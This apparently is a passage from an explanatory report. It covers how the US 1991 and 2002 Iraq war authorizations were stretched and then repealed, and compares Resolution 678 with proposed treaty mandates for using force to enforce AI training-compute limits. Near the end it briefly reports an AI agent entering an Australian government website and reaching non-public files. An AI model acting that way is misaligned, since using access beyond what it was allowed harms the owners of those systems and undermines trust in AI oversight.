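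Congress relied on the UN authorization but described its purpose more narrowly. It listed specific resolutions instead of repeating the Council's phrase "all subsequent relevant resolutions", and none of those it listed required Iraq to disarm. But in the law's introductory clauses, Congress called Iraq's weapons programmes "a grave threat to world peace", so members were aware of that danger when they voted.

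### How the 1991 law outlived the war

On 23 October 2002, more than eleven years after Iraqi troops left Kuwait, the Justice Department concluded in a memorandum that Public Law 102-1 still authorized force. Its lawyers argued that the law, by authorizing force "pursuant to" Resolution 678, adopted both of the resolution's purposes, including restoring peace and security in the area. On their reading, the president could enforce the disarmament terms in Resolution 687 and the demand in Resolution 688 that Iraq stop repressing its people, and could even decide that this required regime change.

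If the reference to Resolution 678 already covered every later resolution on Iraq, Congress had no reason to list eleven resolutions in the statute. The lawyers pointed out that the two lists match, but they did not explain what the statute's list would add under this reading.

They did consider the objection that the listed resolutions had been fully carried out once Iraq left Kuwait, so that the authority had expired. They answered it with evidence of what Congress and presidents had done since:

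- In December 1991 the same Congress declared its "sense", a formal opinion with no binding effect, that it supported "all necessary means" to achieve the goals of Resolution 687. It called this consistent with Public Law 102-1, and made a similar statement about Resolution 688.
- In 1999 Congress amended the law so that presidents had to report on Iraq every 90 days instead of every 60.
- Presidents cited the law for the southern no-fly zone in 1992, the missile strikes of 1996 and Operation Desert Fox in 1998, and Congress acquiesced.

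The first item is the most persuasive because it came from the Congress that had passed the law less than a year earlier. The change to the reports is weaker evidence, since Congress could want information about Iraq without believing the president could still go to war.

A later Congress had expressed the opposite view. In May 1998 it gave its "sense" that no money from a supplementary spending act should pay for offensive operations to enforce weapons inspections unless a new law specifically authorized them, implying that Public Law 102-1 was not enough. The department replied that the statement was not binding, and that a few months later the same Congress had found Iraq in "material and unacceptable breach" of its obligations and urged President Clinton to take "appropriate action".

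Both replies are accurate, but the 1991 statements were not binding either, and the department had relied on them as evidence of what Congress understood. The department could fairly give them more weight because of who made them. The second reply is weaker because Congress had urged Clinton to act "in accordance with the Constitution and relevant laws", which does not settle whether those laws permitted an attack.

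The 1991 law also authorized force only "pursuant to" the UN permission. If that permission had ended with the ceasefire, a president could no longer use force under the law, and Congress could not repair this weakness. The department recognized the problem and relied on its view that the permission had survived.

The department considered the statute helpful but not essential, because it thought the president could attack Iraq on his constitutional authority alone. An old statute was still useful under the War Powers Resolution of 1973, which generally requires a president to end hostilities within sixty days unless Congress has declared war, extended the period or specifically authorized the operation. Both Iraq laws stated that they provided this specific authorization. The department warned that a longer campaign without such a law would raise "significant constitutional issues", although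 presidents have usually denied that the 1973 law can bind them.

### The 2002 authorization

President George W. Bush signed the second law on 16 October 2002. It allowed him to use the armed forces "as he determines to be necessary and appropriate" to defend the United States against "the continuing threat posed by Iraq" and to enforce "all relevant" Council resolutions on Iraq. Within 48 hours of using force, he had to inform Congress that further diplomacy would not be enough. He also had to report to Congress at least every 60 days.

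Congress wrote the broad reading of Resolution 678 into the recitals, which state that the resolution "authorizes" force to compel Iraq to stop developing banned weapons, obstructing inspectors, repressing civilians and threatening its neighbours. Resolution 678 did not mention most of these subjects. By using the present tense, Congress also treated the permission as current. The recitals could not change what the Council had permitted, but they show that Congress had accepted the executive's interpretation.

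That is not surprising, because executive branch lawyers had helped write the law. In a memorandum of 21 October, *Authorization for Use of Military Force Against Iraq Resolution of 2002* (Yoo, 2002), John Yoo wrote that his office had actively helped draft and negotiate it. He considered the law "legally unnecessary" and believed Bush had sought it to show the UN and Iraq that the American people supported enforcing the resolutions. Yoo had advised the White House to say, when Bush signed the law, that the president already had the power he needed.

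Yoo described the law's two purposes as alternatives, although the text joins them with "and". On his reading, a president could rely on the threat posed by Iraq without citing any UN resolution. Later administrations used the law this way.

### Islamic State and Qassem Soleimani

In 2014 the Obama administration began bombing the Islamic State group, which had seized much of northern and western Iraq. It relied mainly on a law of September 2001 that authorized force against those responsible for the 11 September attacks. According to FCNL (2025), a Quaker lobbying group, the administration cited the 2002 Iraq law as an "alternative statutory basis" but said it still wanted Congress to repeal that law. The Heritage Foundation's *Repeal the 1991 and 2002 Gulf and Iraq War Authorizations* quotes a later report in which the administration claimed that both the 2001 and 2002 laws covered the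 group in Iraq, and that the 2002 law also applied in Syria "in certain circumstances".

In 2018 the first Trump administration went further, claiming that the 2002 Iraq authorization covered threats "to, or stemming from, Iraq" and allowed force against them in "Syria or elsewhere". Congress had written about a threat posed *by* Iraq under Saddam Hussein. By 2014 Iraq's government was an American partner, and the Islamic State was a threat to it.

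The wider reading has some support, since the 2002 recitals mention al-Qaeda members in Iraq and the Islamic State grew out of al-Qaeda's Iraqi branch. But members of Congress in 2002 were deciding whether to confront Saddam's government, and they did not debate a war in Syria against an organization that did not yet exist. FCNL adds that no administration cited the 2002 law as its only authority for an operation after 2011, which suggests that government lawyers did not want to depend on it.

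On 3 January 2020 an American drone killed Qassem Soleimani, an Iranian general, in Baghdad. President Trump cited the 2002 law as authority, according to Roll Call's *Congress inches toward reclaiming war powers with AUMF repeals* (2025). His administration also relied on the president's constitutional powers. It told Congress that the law covered threats arising in Iraq even when the Iraqi government was not behind them. Eliot Engel, the Democratic chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, objected that the law had dealt with Saddam Hussein and had nothing to do with Iranian officials.

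The strike took place in Iraq, where militias backed by Iran had attacked Americans, which supports the administration's position. The wording of the law supports it less, because if any danger located in Iraq counts as a threat posed by Iraq, the law would have authorized force against the officials of any state who happened to be there.

### Failed attempts and the repeal

The House first voted to repeal the 2002 law in 2019, as part of its annual defence bill, but the final version left the repeal out. After Soleimani's death, the House passed a separate repeal bill. Trump opposed it, and the Republican Senate did not take it up. In June 2021 the House passed *H. R. 256* (2021) to repeal the 2002 law and, twelve days later, *H. R. 3261* (2021) to repeal the 1991 law. Neither became law, and another House vote in 2022 did not lead to repeal either. On 29 March 2023 the Senate passed *S.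 316* (2023), which would have repealed both laws, but the House did not pass it.

JURIST's *US Senate votes to repeal Iraq military authorizations* (2025) notes that the votes of 2021 and 2023 fell in different sessions. An American bill lapses unless both chambers pass the same text before the two-year Congress ends, so the House's approval in 2021 did not count in 2023. Once both chambers pass a bill, the president must sign it or two-thirds of each chamber must override his veto. A president who wanted to keep an old authorization could therefore block its repeal, as Trump had threatened to do, much as a permanent member can with the reverse veto.

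Members finally secured the repeal by attaching it to the defence authorization act, a large bill that Congress passes every year. On 10 September 2025 the House voted 261 to 167 to add it (Al-Habib, 2025, *Iraq after the repeal of the US war legislations*). In October the Senate accepted a similar amendment from Tim Kaine, a Democrat, and Todd Young, a Republican, without a recorded vote because no senator objected. For the first time, both chambers' versions of the defence bill contained the repeal, and the negotiators kept it.

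The Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 NDAA* (2026) reports that the House approved the compromise bill by 312 to 112 on 10 December and the Senate by 77 to 20 on 17 December. Trump signed it the next day as Public Law 119-60. The bill also covered military pay, construction and much else, so these votes do not measure support for the repeal, for which the House vote in September is a better guide.

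Section 8370 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026 repealed both Public Law 102-1 and the 2002 law. Concerned Veterans for America's *CVA Applauds House Passage of FY2026 NDAA with Historic War Powers Reform* confirms that the section covers both. Meeks (2025), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8*, had earlier proposed repealing the same two laws in the House, under the same heading that Congress used, "Repeal of authorizations for use of military force relating to Iraq". According to Roll Call, Congress had last repealed a war authorization in 1971, when it ended the Gulf of Tonkin resolution on Vietnam.

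Trump made no public comment on the repeal. The White House's *Congressional Bill S. 1071 Signed into Law* (2025) does not mention it.

### Was it worth keeping an old authorization?

Supporters of keeping the laws could argue that they gave presidents flexibility. Nobody had foreseen the Islamic State in 2002, yet in 2014 the 2002 law gave President Obama a second statutory basis for fighting it. If critics or a court had rejected his use of the 2001 law, he could have continued without waiting for Congress.

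The other concern was deterrence, particularly of Iran. During the 2023 debate, Cruz, a Republican senator, proposed amending the repeal bill to include a finding that the Constitution allowed the president to use force against Iranian forces. The amendment was evidently meant to stop Tehran from seeing the repeal as a retreat. The Senate passed the bill without the amendment.

The case for repeal came from both parties. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, argued that the laws had achieved their purposes long ago. In *Rep. Roy Celebrates the Repeal of the 1991, 2002 Authorizations* (2025), published by his office, Republican congressman Chip Roy objected to authorizations that stay in force for decades and "no longer reflect current realities". The strongest evidence for repeal is how the 2002 law was used. Each new interpretation spared a president from asking Congress to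 approve a new conflict and members from voting on one.

The argument from flexibility is also hard to reconcile with the executive's legal position. If the president can order an attack without Congress, as Yoo maintained, an old statute adds little. Congress can act quickly when it wants to, as it did in January 1991. Deterrence depends more on whether an adversary expects an attack than on which statute the president would cite.

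For the same reason, the repeal had a limited effect. Task & Purpose, a military news site, predicted that it would change "nothing" about a president's ability to send troops into combat. That month Trump was bombing alleged drug boats without relying on either Iraq law, and attempts in Congress to stop him had failed. By spring 2026 the United States was at war with Iran. The prediction is slightly too strong, because presidents can no longer use the Iraq laws to avoid the sixty-day limit. But the 2001 law, which has supported many more operations than the Iraq laws, remains in force.

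### Why the repeal did not affect Resolution 678

The two American laws governed relations between the president and Congress. The 1991 law depended on Resolution 678, but its repeal did not affect the resolution, which only the Security Council can amend or end. Britain and Australia relied on the UN permission in 2003 without needing any act of Congress.

At most, the repeal is later practice showing how the United States now regards the permission. Young said Congress was acting "to formally end these two wars", as quoted in Ripon Advance's *Young's amendment to NDAA becomes law, repeals military force against Iraq*. A lawyer could cite that as a sign that Washington considers the purposes of Resolution 678 fulfilled. The evidence is weak because section 8370 does not mention the resolution, and the executive branch, which represents the United States at the UN, did not explain its view.

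## 2023 to 2026: proposals for standing mandates to enforce limits on AI

The American Iraq laws and Resolution 678 both outlasted the crises that produced them. Since 2023, several writers have proposed a standing mandate that might have to last for decades. It would authorize states in advance to use force against anyone who trains AI systems above an agreed size. As of early October 2026, no international body held such a mandate, and the proposals existed only as drafts. The drafts settle some questions that Resolution 678 left open, but not who decides that a breach has occurred or when the authorization ends.

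### From a magazine article to draft treaties

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), brought the idea to a wide audience in a March 2023 *Time* article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*. He called for a worldwide limit on the computing power used to train an AI system, which would fall as training methods improved. He wrote that if a country outside the agreement built a large computing cluster, states should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike".

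Yudkowsky later accepted that an alliance that threatens to strike non-members would be extraordinary. He cited Israel's 1981 raid on an Iraqi nuclear reactor as a precedent, though the Security Council had condemned it. A commenter on a republished copy of the article objected that the raid was unlawful and said they knew of no treaty that allows force against a non-member that has not attacked first.

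Another early text, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, borrowed the Council's vocabulary for its preamble, which refers to measures "to safeguard international peace and security". This wording does little harm in a preamble, but a similar phrase in an operative paragraph of Resolution 678 supported the broadest readings of that mandate.

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at every mental task, with present methods would lead to human extinction. MIRI's governance team wrote a treaty to go with the book, according to MIRI's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. The annotated text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, opens with an admission that its writers are "not well-versed in international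 law". In November 2025 Scher, Abecassis and colleagues revised the treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*.

Neither version is close to adoption. MIRI's *Summary* (2026), posted in May, still presents the revised text as one example of a possible agreement. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) published the text in conference proceedings in July and repeated that the political will for it does not yet exist.

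Both drafts limit training by the number of calculations it uses, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Parties must prohibit any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need reporting and approval, while smaller runs are unrestricted. The upper limit would have prohibited the training of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, which used about three times that much computation.

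### The clauses that proved elastic over Iraq

Article XII of both drafts lets states take "Protective Actions", including military ones, to enforce these limits. The table compares it and related articles with paragraphs 2 and 4 of Resolution 678.

| Point | Resolution 678 | The two MIRI drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Iraq fails to implement the listed resolutions by 15 January 1991 | "credible evidence" that a state or other actor is conducting, or "imminently intends to conduct", activities aimed at superintelligence |
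| Purpose | To uphold Resolution 660 and "all subsequent relevant resolutions", and to restore peace and security in the area | To prevent the development or deployment of superintelligence |
| Who finds a breach | Not stated | An Executive Council may do so, but states may act without its finding |
| Who may act | States "co-operating with the Government of Kuwait" | Any party |
| Means | "all necessary means" | "necessary and proportionate" actions, such as cyber sabotage, seizure of chips and military strikes on hardware |
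| Reporting | A request to keep the Council "regularly informed" | A public statement at the start "or as soon as security permits" |
| End date | None | None for the permission itself, though each action must stop when the threat has gone |

The trigger requires that the accused be aiming at superintelligence. Article II presumes that aim whenever development is unauthorized and exceeds the numerical training limits, so no separate proof of intent is needed. This improves on "material breach", which governments could not measure and never agreed how to apply.

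However, the head of the agreement's technical body can change the limit immediately for thirty days if waiting would create a security risk, and the Executive Council can then keep the change. A lower limit would widen the permission to use force without a separate vote on force. The phrase "all subsequent relevant resolutions" had the same effect under the wide reading of Resolution 678. The words "imminently intends" are also a problem because they let a state act on its own view of another government's plans.

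The purpose is much narrower than in 1990. States may not use Protective Actions "as a pretext for" regime change, seizing territory or broader military objectives, nor may they occupy territory permanently. Bush's demand in 2003 that Saddam Hussein leave Iraq would have been hard to defend under that rule. But a government could still use Lord Goldsmith's distinction between aim and method to argue that it was removing a regime only because nothing else would stop a secret AI programme, and that this was not a pretext. The list of permitted means does not exclude such an operation, because it is not exhaustive.

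Both drafts come close to the American position of 2003, that each state may judge for itself whether there has been a breach. They do require a party accused of violating the agreement to acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days, though, and the Executive Council can then rule and recommend Protective Actions. In their commentary, Scher and colleagues hope this is quick enough for parties to wait for a ruling. They also concede that no agreement can stop a party from acting when it thinks its security requires it. That prediction may be true, but it is a poor reason to give the party legal permission in advance.

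The two versions differ most on the Executive Council. In the book's draft, it has fifteen members, including the five permanent members of the Security Council, and decides most matters by majority. In the November version, it begins with only the United States and China and decides by consensus. Scher and colleagues wanted the agreement to reflect where power over AI lies and to be easy to adjust.

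The change weakens the main control on abuse. The Executive Council must review every Protective Action and may respond if it finds one unnecessary or disproportionate. Under the later draft, the United States could block a finding against itself that a majority could have made under the book's draft.

The reporting rules are the best part of both drafts. The acting state must publish what it is targeting, explain why, state the conditions under which it will stop, and promise to stop when they are met. Neither the United States nor Britain had to do that in 2003. But the state writes its own conditions and may delay the statement for security reasons.

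An action must end when the coalition certifies that the dangerous activities have stopped, the target verifiably surrenders or destroys the chips, or the acting state decides that the threat has passed. The November version does not specify which coalition body certifies that the activities have stopped. If it is the Executive Council, the United States or China could prolong its own campaign by refusing consent, at least until someone verified that the chips had been surrendered or destroyed.

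Both drafts are "of unlimited duration". Parties hold a review conference every three years, but the conference cannot end Article XII. Repeal requires an amendment, which any party can block under the book's draft and either the United States or China can block under the later one. This has the same effect as the reverse veto in the Security Council. A state may withdraw on twelve months' notice, but it remains a possible target afterwards.

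The lack of an end date matters more in these proposals than it did in Resolution 678, because a mandate to prevent something never visibly achieves its purpose. Everyone could see when Kuwait had been liberated, so lawyers could argue that the 678 mandate had achieved its purpose and lapsed.

### Whether a treaty can grant this permission

Article XII "authorizes" Protective Actions, but under the UN Charter, authorization comes from the Security Council. States cannot create it by agreement among themselves, because Article 103 of the Charter gives their Charter duties, including the ban on force, priority over any other treaty. The drafts give the Council a small role. They say states should first try milder steps, such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the Council, but may skip these in an emergency.

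The legal position is simplest between parties. A state can lawfully consent to foreign forces acting on its territory, and ratifying Article XII might count as advance consent. It is doubtful whether that consent would still hold if the government objected on the day of the strike. Parties also promise not to treat a proper Protective Action as aggression.

A treaty cannot impose duties on a state that has not joined it, so a non-party that trained a large model would violate no obligation under the agreement. For such cases, the drafts rely on Article 51 of the Charter and claim that self-defence "may require pre-emptive actions" against superintelligence. David Abecassis, who co-wrote the November version, describes the project as a "defensive military coalition".

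That claim goes well beyond the text of Article 51, which requires an armed attack. Even lawyers who accept self-defence against an imminent attack would have difficulty applying it to a training run, which may produce nothing dangerous and may not be meant as an attack on anyone. If the danger is as great as MIRI believes, governments might stretch the law in response, but they would be relying on necessity rather than on the treaty.

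The historical precedents cited to show that such measures are feasible are weaker than they look. Scher and colleagues list Operation Desert Fox as a case in which Iraq's defiance of inspectors led to force. It shows that two states could bomb a country for obstructing inspections, but not that the bombing was lawful, a claim few other Council members supported.

The proposals cite Resolution 1718 for the rule that a state remains a target after withdrawal. The Council adopted that resolution against North Korea after it had left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The resolution is good authority for imposing sanctions on a state that has withdrawn, but it did not authorize the use of force.

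### Deterrence without a mandate

A separate proposal does not rely on legal permission. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (early 2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that great powers would sabotage a rival's AI project before it gave the rival a decisive advantage. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with nuclear deterrence. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) defended the theory against critics and restated its premise that states would threaten projects they "perceived as imminent threats to their survival". Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* explains that the sabotage could range from cyberattacks to strikes on data centres and their power supply.

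MAIM describes how states might behave but gives them no right to act that way. The threatened state judges the danger, chooses the means and decides when to stop, so most of the points in the table have no counterpart in MAIM. A state that attacked would have to justify itself under Article 51. Because MAIM creates no mandate, states could not stretch one later, but they would also have no agreed limits.

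Its effect on AI development is also uncertain. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) accepts that deterrence discourages a race to some extent but considers it implausible that sabotage could halt progress permanently. If developers learned to resist cyberattacks and other sabotage, deterrence would depend on threatening missile strikes, which the paper calls "dangerously unstable".

### What governments have agreed

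The Security Council discussed the dangers of AI on 23 September 2026, at a meeting convened by France. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, asked for common testing standards, better verification, international reporting of serious incidents and a ban on using AI to make biological weapons (Hürriyet Daily News, *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules*, 2026). The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio called for licensing of the most advanced systems (Stanciuc, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*, 2026). Britain plans to pursue a single set of global standards when it leads the G20 in 2027 (The Free Press Journal, *AI Leaders Urge UN For Global Safeguards*, 2026). None of these proposals would permit states to use force.

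The United States opposed even the milder proposals. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Council that Washington "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme of control of superintelligence" (Yeni Şafak, *US 'totally rejects' globalist controls on superintelligence at UN*). Because the United States has a veto, the Council cannot adopt a mandate while Washington holds that position. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, was more favourable to cooperation and spoke of better regulation, emergency response and cross-border work (The Indian Express, *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*). He also criticized major powers that seek "digital hegemony", which suggests that China may have little enthusiasm for foreign inspection.

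Two days later, after a summit in Washington between President Trump and President Xi Jinping, the United States and China announced a dialogue on AI and a communication channel for incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which commit them "to exchange views on risks and benefits". The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while Beijing's version refers to AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the next meeting is due by November.

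The summit produced no formal agreement on AI (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). Trump had said beforehand that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is", while Xi stressed human control (Khaleej Times, *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*, 2026). Experts quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expect the US and China to set up a system for notifying each other of incidents, but not comprehensive governance. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said the two governments must still agree on how serious an incident must be before one reports it to the other.

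Scher and colleagues describe a hypothetical path to their agreement, with secure communication channels among the early stages. Enforcement would come only after inspections, tested verification methods and agreed limits, and the two governments have negotiated none of these.

### A worked example: a compute limit that grows old

The following clause is an invented example, and no government or organization has proposed it. Suppose that in 2027 the Security Council adopts this paragraph:

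> *Authorizes* Member States to use all necessary means to enforce the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP on the training of AI systems and to restore international security.

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year, because algorithms improve. If that continues, the computation needed after *t* years to match a system trained at the 2027 limit is 10²⁴ ÷ 3ᵗ:

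- after one year, about 3.3 × 10²³ FLOP;
- after three years, about 3.7 × 10²² FLOP;
- after five years, about 4.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

By 2032 a developer could therefore match the forbidden system with less than 0.5% of the computation. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, perform 10²² FLOP in roughly a week. They would take about two years to complete a run at the 2027 limit, but three days to complete the equivalent run in 2032.

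State A now discovers that State B is training a system with 5 × 10²¹ FLOP, and bombs the data centre. B answers that it used one two-hundredth of the permitted amount. B is clearly right under the clause's first purpose, because it stayed below the numerical limit the Council set.

A relies on the second purpose, to "restore international security." It argues that the Council set the limit to keep dangerous systems from being built, and that B is building one. It also argues that the quoted words must add something to the limit, or the Council would not have included them. Lawyers made the same argument about "peace and security in the area" in Resolution 678, and the wording here does not confine the permission to an area. If A is a permanent member, it can veto any resolution that rejects its reading.

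The clause is also too broad. If a company used 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 2032 to train a harmless system for a narrow purpose, it would break the limit, and any state could lawfully attack the company.

A safer version might read:

The draft resolution would authorize the States listed in its annex, acting jointly, to stop any training run that exceeds the limit in force on the day the run began, at a facility named in a certificate from the inspection body. The body could issue a certificate by a two-thirds vote, after giving the accused State 72 hours to open the facility. Neither that State nor its accuser could vote. The listed States could disconnect, seize or disable the chips at the facility, but could destroy them by armed attack only if other measures had failed. They could not hold territory or seek to remove a government. They would have to send the Council their evidence and a list of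 targets within 24 hours of acting. A certificate would lapse after 30 days. The authorization would expire after twelve months unless the Council renewed it, and no later breach would revive it. Only the Council could change the limit, and any measure not described in the resolution would require its further decision.

Each safeguard has a price:

| Safeguard | Cost in speed | Cost in deterrence |
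|---|---|---|
| Only the Council changes the limit | A lower limit needs nine votes and no veto while algorithms keep improving | Developers can work safely just below the old number |
| No general security purpose | States need a new decision before they can act against a dangerous small system | A government need not fear attack over such a system |
| Certificate from inspectors | At least three days, and more if the vote is close | The accused can hope to win over a third of the voters |
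| Listed states acting jointly | They need time to agree on a plan | One reluctant member can hold up the rest |
| Limits on means | Milder measures use up time | A government knows that it will probably survive a violation |
| Evidence within 24 hours | Little, because the duty begins after the action | Published evidence may teach others what to hide |
| Expiry | None until renewal is due | A developer may wait for a veto to end the mandate |

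Under this version A could not have bombed B in 2032. If B's system was dangerous, that is a serious loss. The drafters could reduce it by dividing the limit by three each year on a schedule fixed in advance. This would avoid repeated votes, but the schedule would be wrong whenever progress was faster or slower than expected. Scher and colleagues quote an estimate that the invention of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven in a single step. A falling limit would also reach small clusters within a few years. Scher and colleagues warn that ordinary consumer computers could eventually become dangerous if the trend continued, so they also want to restrict research on algorithms.

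Paragraph 2 lets the mandate work without a Council vote on each case. The permanent members would have to give up their veto over individual strikes when they adopted the resolution, as they did over the return of sanctions in the snapback procedure. They might well refuse to do the same for military force.

### The case for permission in advance

Supporters first argue that if a country decided to ignore the rules, others might have little warning and little time to stop it. The Council took months to adopt Resolution 678, and a government that already had enough chips might finish a forbidden training run in less time. Scher and colleagues worry about this because the agreement they propose leaves existing chips in place under supervision.

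They also note in their commentary that an agreement could leave military enforcement unmentioned, as similar treaties often do, but they think an explicit threat deters violations more effectively. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky wants a legal line "drawn sharply and conservatively" because nobody knows at what point AI becomes uncontrollable.

Another reason for a standing mandate is that any permanent member could use its veto to shield a developer if every act of AI enforcement needed a new resolution. Governments may accept a rule before anyone knows who will break it, then protect an ally accused of breaking it. In April 2026, Russia and China vetoed a draft resolution on the Strait of Hormuz even after it had been weakened.

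The argument about warning is the strongest of these, but it supports a fast procedure more than a right for each state to judge alone. Inspectors stationed at large data centres could report a violation within hours, and a certificate could follow in days. For deterrence to work, a government must also believe that complying will keep it safe. A clause weakens that belief if its wording on international security allows it to be applied to lawful systems.

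### The case against

The states that invaded Iraq in 2003 were confident that it had banned weapons, but searchers later found no stockpiles. Evidence about AI could be at least as uncertain. Scher and colleagues note that inspectors must know where chips are to verify how they are being used, and that with present technology they also need physical access to them. A case against a secretive state outside the agreement would therefore rest largely on intelligence reports, and a strike based on a mistaken report could not be undone.

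A successful strike may also achieve little, because once training has finished, the developer can copy the model and run it elsewhere. The drafts accept this for models that companies have already released openly, and try only to prevent large modifications to them. Destroying a data centre helps if it happens before training ends, which puts pressure on governments to act early and on weaker evidence.

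Authorizing force in advance also separates the people who grant permission from those who use it. The ministers who voted in November 1990 were thinking about Kuwait, and could not be asked to take responsibility for a war twelve years later. The gap would be wider with AI, because the people drafting the mandate cannot know what future systems will be like. A yearly vote would narrow the gap but make the mandate less certain.

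The case for advance permission is therefore strongest for a short mandate that covers only states that have consented, requires a finding by inspectors and permits only the disabling of named facilities. It is weakest for the power in Article XII that lets one government, on its own evidence, strike a state that has not consented.

### Where the comparison with Iraq fails

Resolution 678 concerned one state, Iraq, which had invaded Kuwait, and lawyers could interpret it using twelve years of dealings between Iraq and the Council. A mandate on AI would cover unknown future offenders, many of them companies. The Council has imposed general duties on all states before, notably in Resolution 1540 of 2004, which requires them to keep weapons of mass destruction from terrorists and other non-state actors. But the Council did not authorize force against states that failed to comply.

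It might be unclear whom to blame. While the Council was meeting in September 2026, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that an AI agent developed by the American company OpenAI had entered an Australian government website in June and gained access to non-public files (The Indian Express). Nothing suggests that the American government ordered it. A mandate aimed at states would have to specify when a government is responsible for a company's software.

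Iraq's disarmament obligations meant the same thing in 2003 as in 1991, whereas a limit on AI training may become meaningless within a few years. The natural lesson of Resolution 678 is that the Council should write specific terms that leave no room for expansion. That is harder to do when the terms go out of date so fast.

The largest difference is in the possible targets. The United States and China, the two leaders in AI, have nuclear weapons and permanent seats on the Council, whereas Iraq was a defeated country with neither. Either can veto a mandate against itself. Even if it had agreed to one in advance, other states would be unlikely to bomb its data centres on the basis of a certificate, because fear of nuclear retaliation would restrain them far more than the mandate's wording. In practice, they could enforce such a mandate only against weaker countries, which are not the ones building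 the most advanced systems.
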